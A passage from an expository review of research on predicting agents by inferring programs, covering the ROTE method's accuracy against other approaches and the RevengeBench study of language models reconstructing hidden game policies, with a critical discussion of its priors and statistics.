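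Where the difference does matter, the observer can use the paper's statistical test. It combines several features of the agent's actions into one score and estimates during play how that score should vary if the hypothesised type is right. The paper mentions three sources of replacements for a rejected type, namely experts, automatic generation from a description of the problem, and records of past behaviour, and language models have since become another.

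### Programs written by a language model

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, introduce a method named ROTE, short for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables. It treats an agent's behaviour as a script that a short program can carry out, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and makes no attempt to infer beliefs or goals. The method has four steps:

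1. A language model receives the record of what the agent saw and did, and writes a Python program that would behave in the same way. It does this 30 times.
2. Each program runs on the recorded situations. The action it predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities over the whole record, and then by a prior weight for the program.
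4. The programs run on the current situation, and their weighted votes give the prediction.

The noise term works like the error rate in the running example. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the others, so each mistake divides its weight by 45 relative to a program that was right. If a program predicts none of 20 actions correctly, ROTE has the language model write a replacement, up to twice.

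Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. Construction is a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks, in which an agent can move in four directions, stay still, pick up a block or put one down. Partnr simulates a household robot that sees only part of a home and has 19 tools for actions such as picking up an object or exploring a room. The agents in Partnr were themselves language models doing chores, and ROTE had to predict only which tool they would use next.

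For Construction the researchers wrote ten behaviours by hand. Seven follow simple movement rules:

- cycling between a green, a blue and a purple block;
- patrolling the outer wall clockwise;
- patrolling it anticlockwise;
- going left and right between walls;
- going up and down between walls;
- tracing an L shape;
- sweeping the grid row by row like a snake.

The other three search for the best path to a target. One carries a blue block to another blue block, one takes a green block to a corner, and the third visits the four corners while avoiding coloured blocks. Each behaviour produced 100 recordings of 50 steps.

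ROTE was compared with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy actions from examples. AutoToM uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, then calculates which action would follow from them. The third method prompts a language model directly for the next action.

### How accurate ROTE is

The table shows the best accuracy of each method that uses a language model, across the models and variants tested. In Construction, the task was to predict a series of about ten actions without seeing how the game continued. The last column gives the accuracy of choosing uniformly at random.

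| Whose behaviour | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People in Construction | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Language models in Partnr | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE clearly beats both rivals, but both are hardly better than chance at predicting people. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that it failed to work with them. ROTE also depends heavily on the model. Its best accuracy on scripted agents falls from 52 to 31 per cent with a general-purpose model instead of one trained for programming. All the models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters. The paper reports that ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in both environments.

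In the human study, ten people were recorded acting out their own interpretation of each of the ten behaviours. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. In a further study, people predicted the actions of the scripted agents. ROTE predicted human actions about as accurately as people did. On scripted agents it was not significantly less accurate than people (p = 0.31 for the next step and 0.17 for several steps), but in a small study this is weak evidence that the accuracies are equal. However, the human predictors had an advantage, because they first saw three other recordings of the same agent.

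Whether ROTE or people predicted better depended on the behaviour, which the averages don't show. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive behaviours, such as the L shape, while people were better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But people also did better on the clockwise patrol, which is repetitive, so repetition doesn't fully explain the difference.

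ROTE can predict well without finding the right rule. In one published example, the language model describes a patrolling agent as exploring more or less at random. In another, the program it wrote for an agent in Construction picks a random permitted move whenever there is no block to interact with. Such a program can receive weight if the alternatives are worse. Still, some of the programs capture something general, because they predicted the same agent in a new grid better than the rival methods did, without further updating.

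The Bayesian averaging seems to have contributed little. Jha and colleagues compared keeping the best 30 programs, the best ten and only the best one, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. Most of the accuracy appears to come from writing plausible programs and discarding those that don't fit.

### Whether ROTE's prior is a universal prior

The paper cites Solomonoff to justify its search for short programs, and ROTE prompts the language model for concise code. But ROTE calculates a program's prior as the probability that the language model gave to the program's text, not as 2^(−length). This probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, the short pieces that the model produces one at a time.

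The two are related because every token has a probability below one, so the product tends to be smaller for longer programs. If each token has a probability of 0.9, thirty extra tokens divide the weight by about 24, roughly half the penalty for one wrong prediction at ε = 0.1. Since any probability corresponds to an ideal code length, the language model acts somewhat like a reference machine, with short codes for the kinds of program that were common in its training data. Its code lengths depend on a great deal of knowledge about what people write, whereas the proposals for a natural machine tried to avoid favouring any particular content.

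The differences are large, though. A prior should not depend on the evidence, but the language model assigns these probabilities after reading the agent's moves. A program that fits the moves is therefore more likely to get a high prior, and Bayes' rule then counts the same fit again. The published procedure also draws programs from the language model and then multiplies their weights by the probability of drawing them, which counts that probability twice. Standard importance sampling would divide by it.

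ROTE also gives no weight to any program that the language model didn't write. Any short list of hypotheses has this weakness, but ROTE can generate a new list for each agent.

Jha and colleagues report that shorter programs went with higher accuracy, and they take this as support for Occam's razor. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they compared average length with average accuracy as they varied the number of programs, and something else that changed with that number could explain both. Another possible explanation is that a language model writes less code when it has correctly identified a simple behaviour.

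### Reconstructing hidden game programs

In a harder test, the observer must write a single program that reproduces the agent's behaviour, and may experiment. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models 75 hidden policies to reconstruct, 15 in each of five games: BattleSnake, Halite, Poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Language models had written the policies for earlier programming tournaments, and the longest has more than 400 lines of code. The selection included only the strongest policies, partly to exclude trivial ones such as a poker player that always folds.

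The learner starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to improve it. In each round, it sees how the hidden policy plays against 20 opponents and where its own program would have acted differently. It can also write up to five opponents of its own to play against the hidden policy. It can test the policy in a particular situation only by designing an opponent that makes the situation arise.

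The score compares the two programs' actions in situations that the hidden policy reached. The distance between two actions runs from 0 to 1 and is defined differently for each game. In BattleSnake, where a player picks one of four directions, any difference counts as 1. In Poker, folding when the hidden policy would bet counts as 1, but betting a slightly different amount counts for much less. The main result is the share of the starting program's distance that the learner eliminates.

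GPT-5 did best in the main comparison, with 71.9 per cent, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, with 33.8 per cent. The top four models all exceeded 68 per cent. No model eliminated at least 99 per cent of the distance for more than 7 of the 75 policies. The results depend on the software a model works through and on how much reasoning it does. GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent in a different programming tool at high reasoning effort. A policy's playing strength was almost unrelated to how hard it was to reconstruct.

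These scores use each learner's best round, but between 16 and 55 per cent of the reconstructions, depending on the model, ended further from the hidden policy than they had been in an earlier round. An observer that has to act on its latest hypothesis would therefore score lower.

### With and without probing

Rahmani and colleagues compared learning with and without probes for four of the models. The table gives the average distance that remained, so lower is better. Picking five programs at random from the tournament pool and keeping the closest would leave a distance of 0.35.

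| Model | With probes | Without probes | Best of five programs, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 | No valid programs |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 | No valid programs |

Most of the improvement came from watching. Probing reduced the distance in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, by the paper's count, but the average reduction was only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, 0.052 on average. The paper says that probing helps some models and does not hurt others, but GPT-5.4-mini did much worse in BattleSnake with probes (0.32) than without them (0.21). Such differences are hard to interpret because each model made only one attempt per policy. When Gemma 4 31B repeated the task five times, its results in Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble varied about as much between attempts as between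 policies.

Experiment quality may explain part of the pattern. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and produce more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often used an opponent that did nothing. Some models also wasted probes on code that didn't run.

Probing carried unusually little risk in this test because the hidden policies didn't learn, conceal their strategy or retaliate in one game for moves in an earlier one, and the learner lost no points by provoking them. An observer playing a real game against grim trigger can't probe as freely, because a single defection ends cooperation permanently.

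The last column of the table shows a method modelled on ROTE. The language model writes five programs from one round of observations, and a formula chooses among them:

score = −10 × distance − 0.01 × (lines of code / 100)

The method penalizes program length only slightly. A hundred extra lines add the same penalty as an extra distance of 0.001. Under a universal prior, even 100 lines of ten characters each would add 8,000 bits, at 8 bits per character. The method's poor results are therefore weak evidence about priors based on program length. They also don't show how much revising a program helps by itself, because the other learners saw five rounds of play instead of one.

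Language models may be well suited to these targets because language models wrote them. The learner probably assigns high probability to the same kinds of rule as the models that wrote the policies. On the subjectivist view, a good prior for this population should do this, but that gives no reason to expect the same success with an animal or an agent that evolved in a simulation.

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether an imperfect reconstruction is useful. They asked five language models to write programs that would beat a hidden policy, and gave them either no information about it, the reconstructed code or the true code. In four games, every model won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and even more often with the true code. The models that did worst without information gained the most. The test used the five policies in each game that the learners had reconstructed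 best, so a typical reconstruction may help less.
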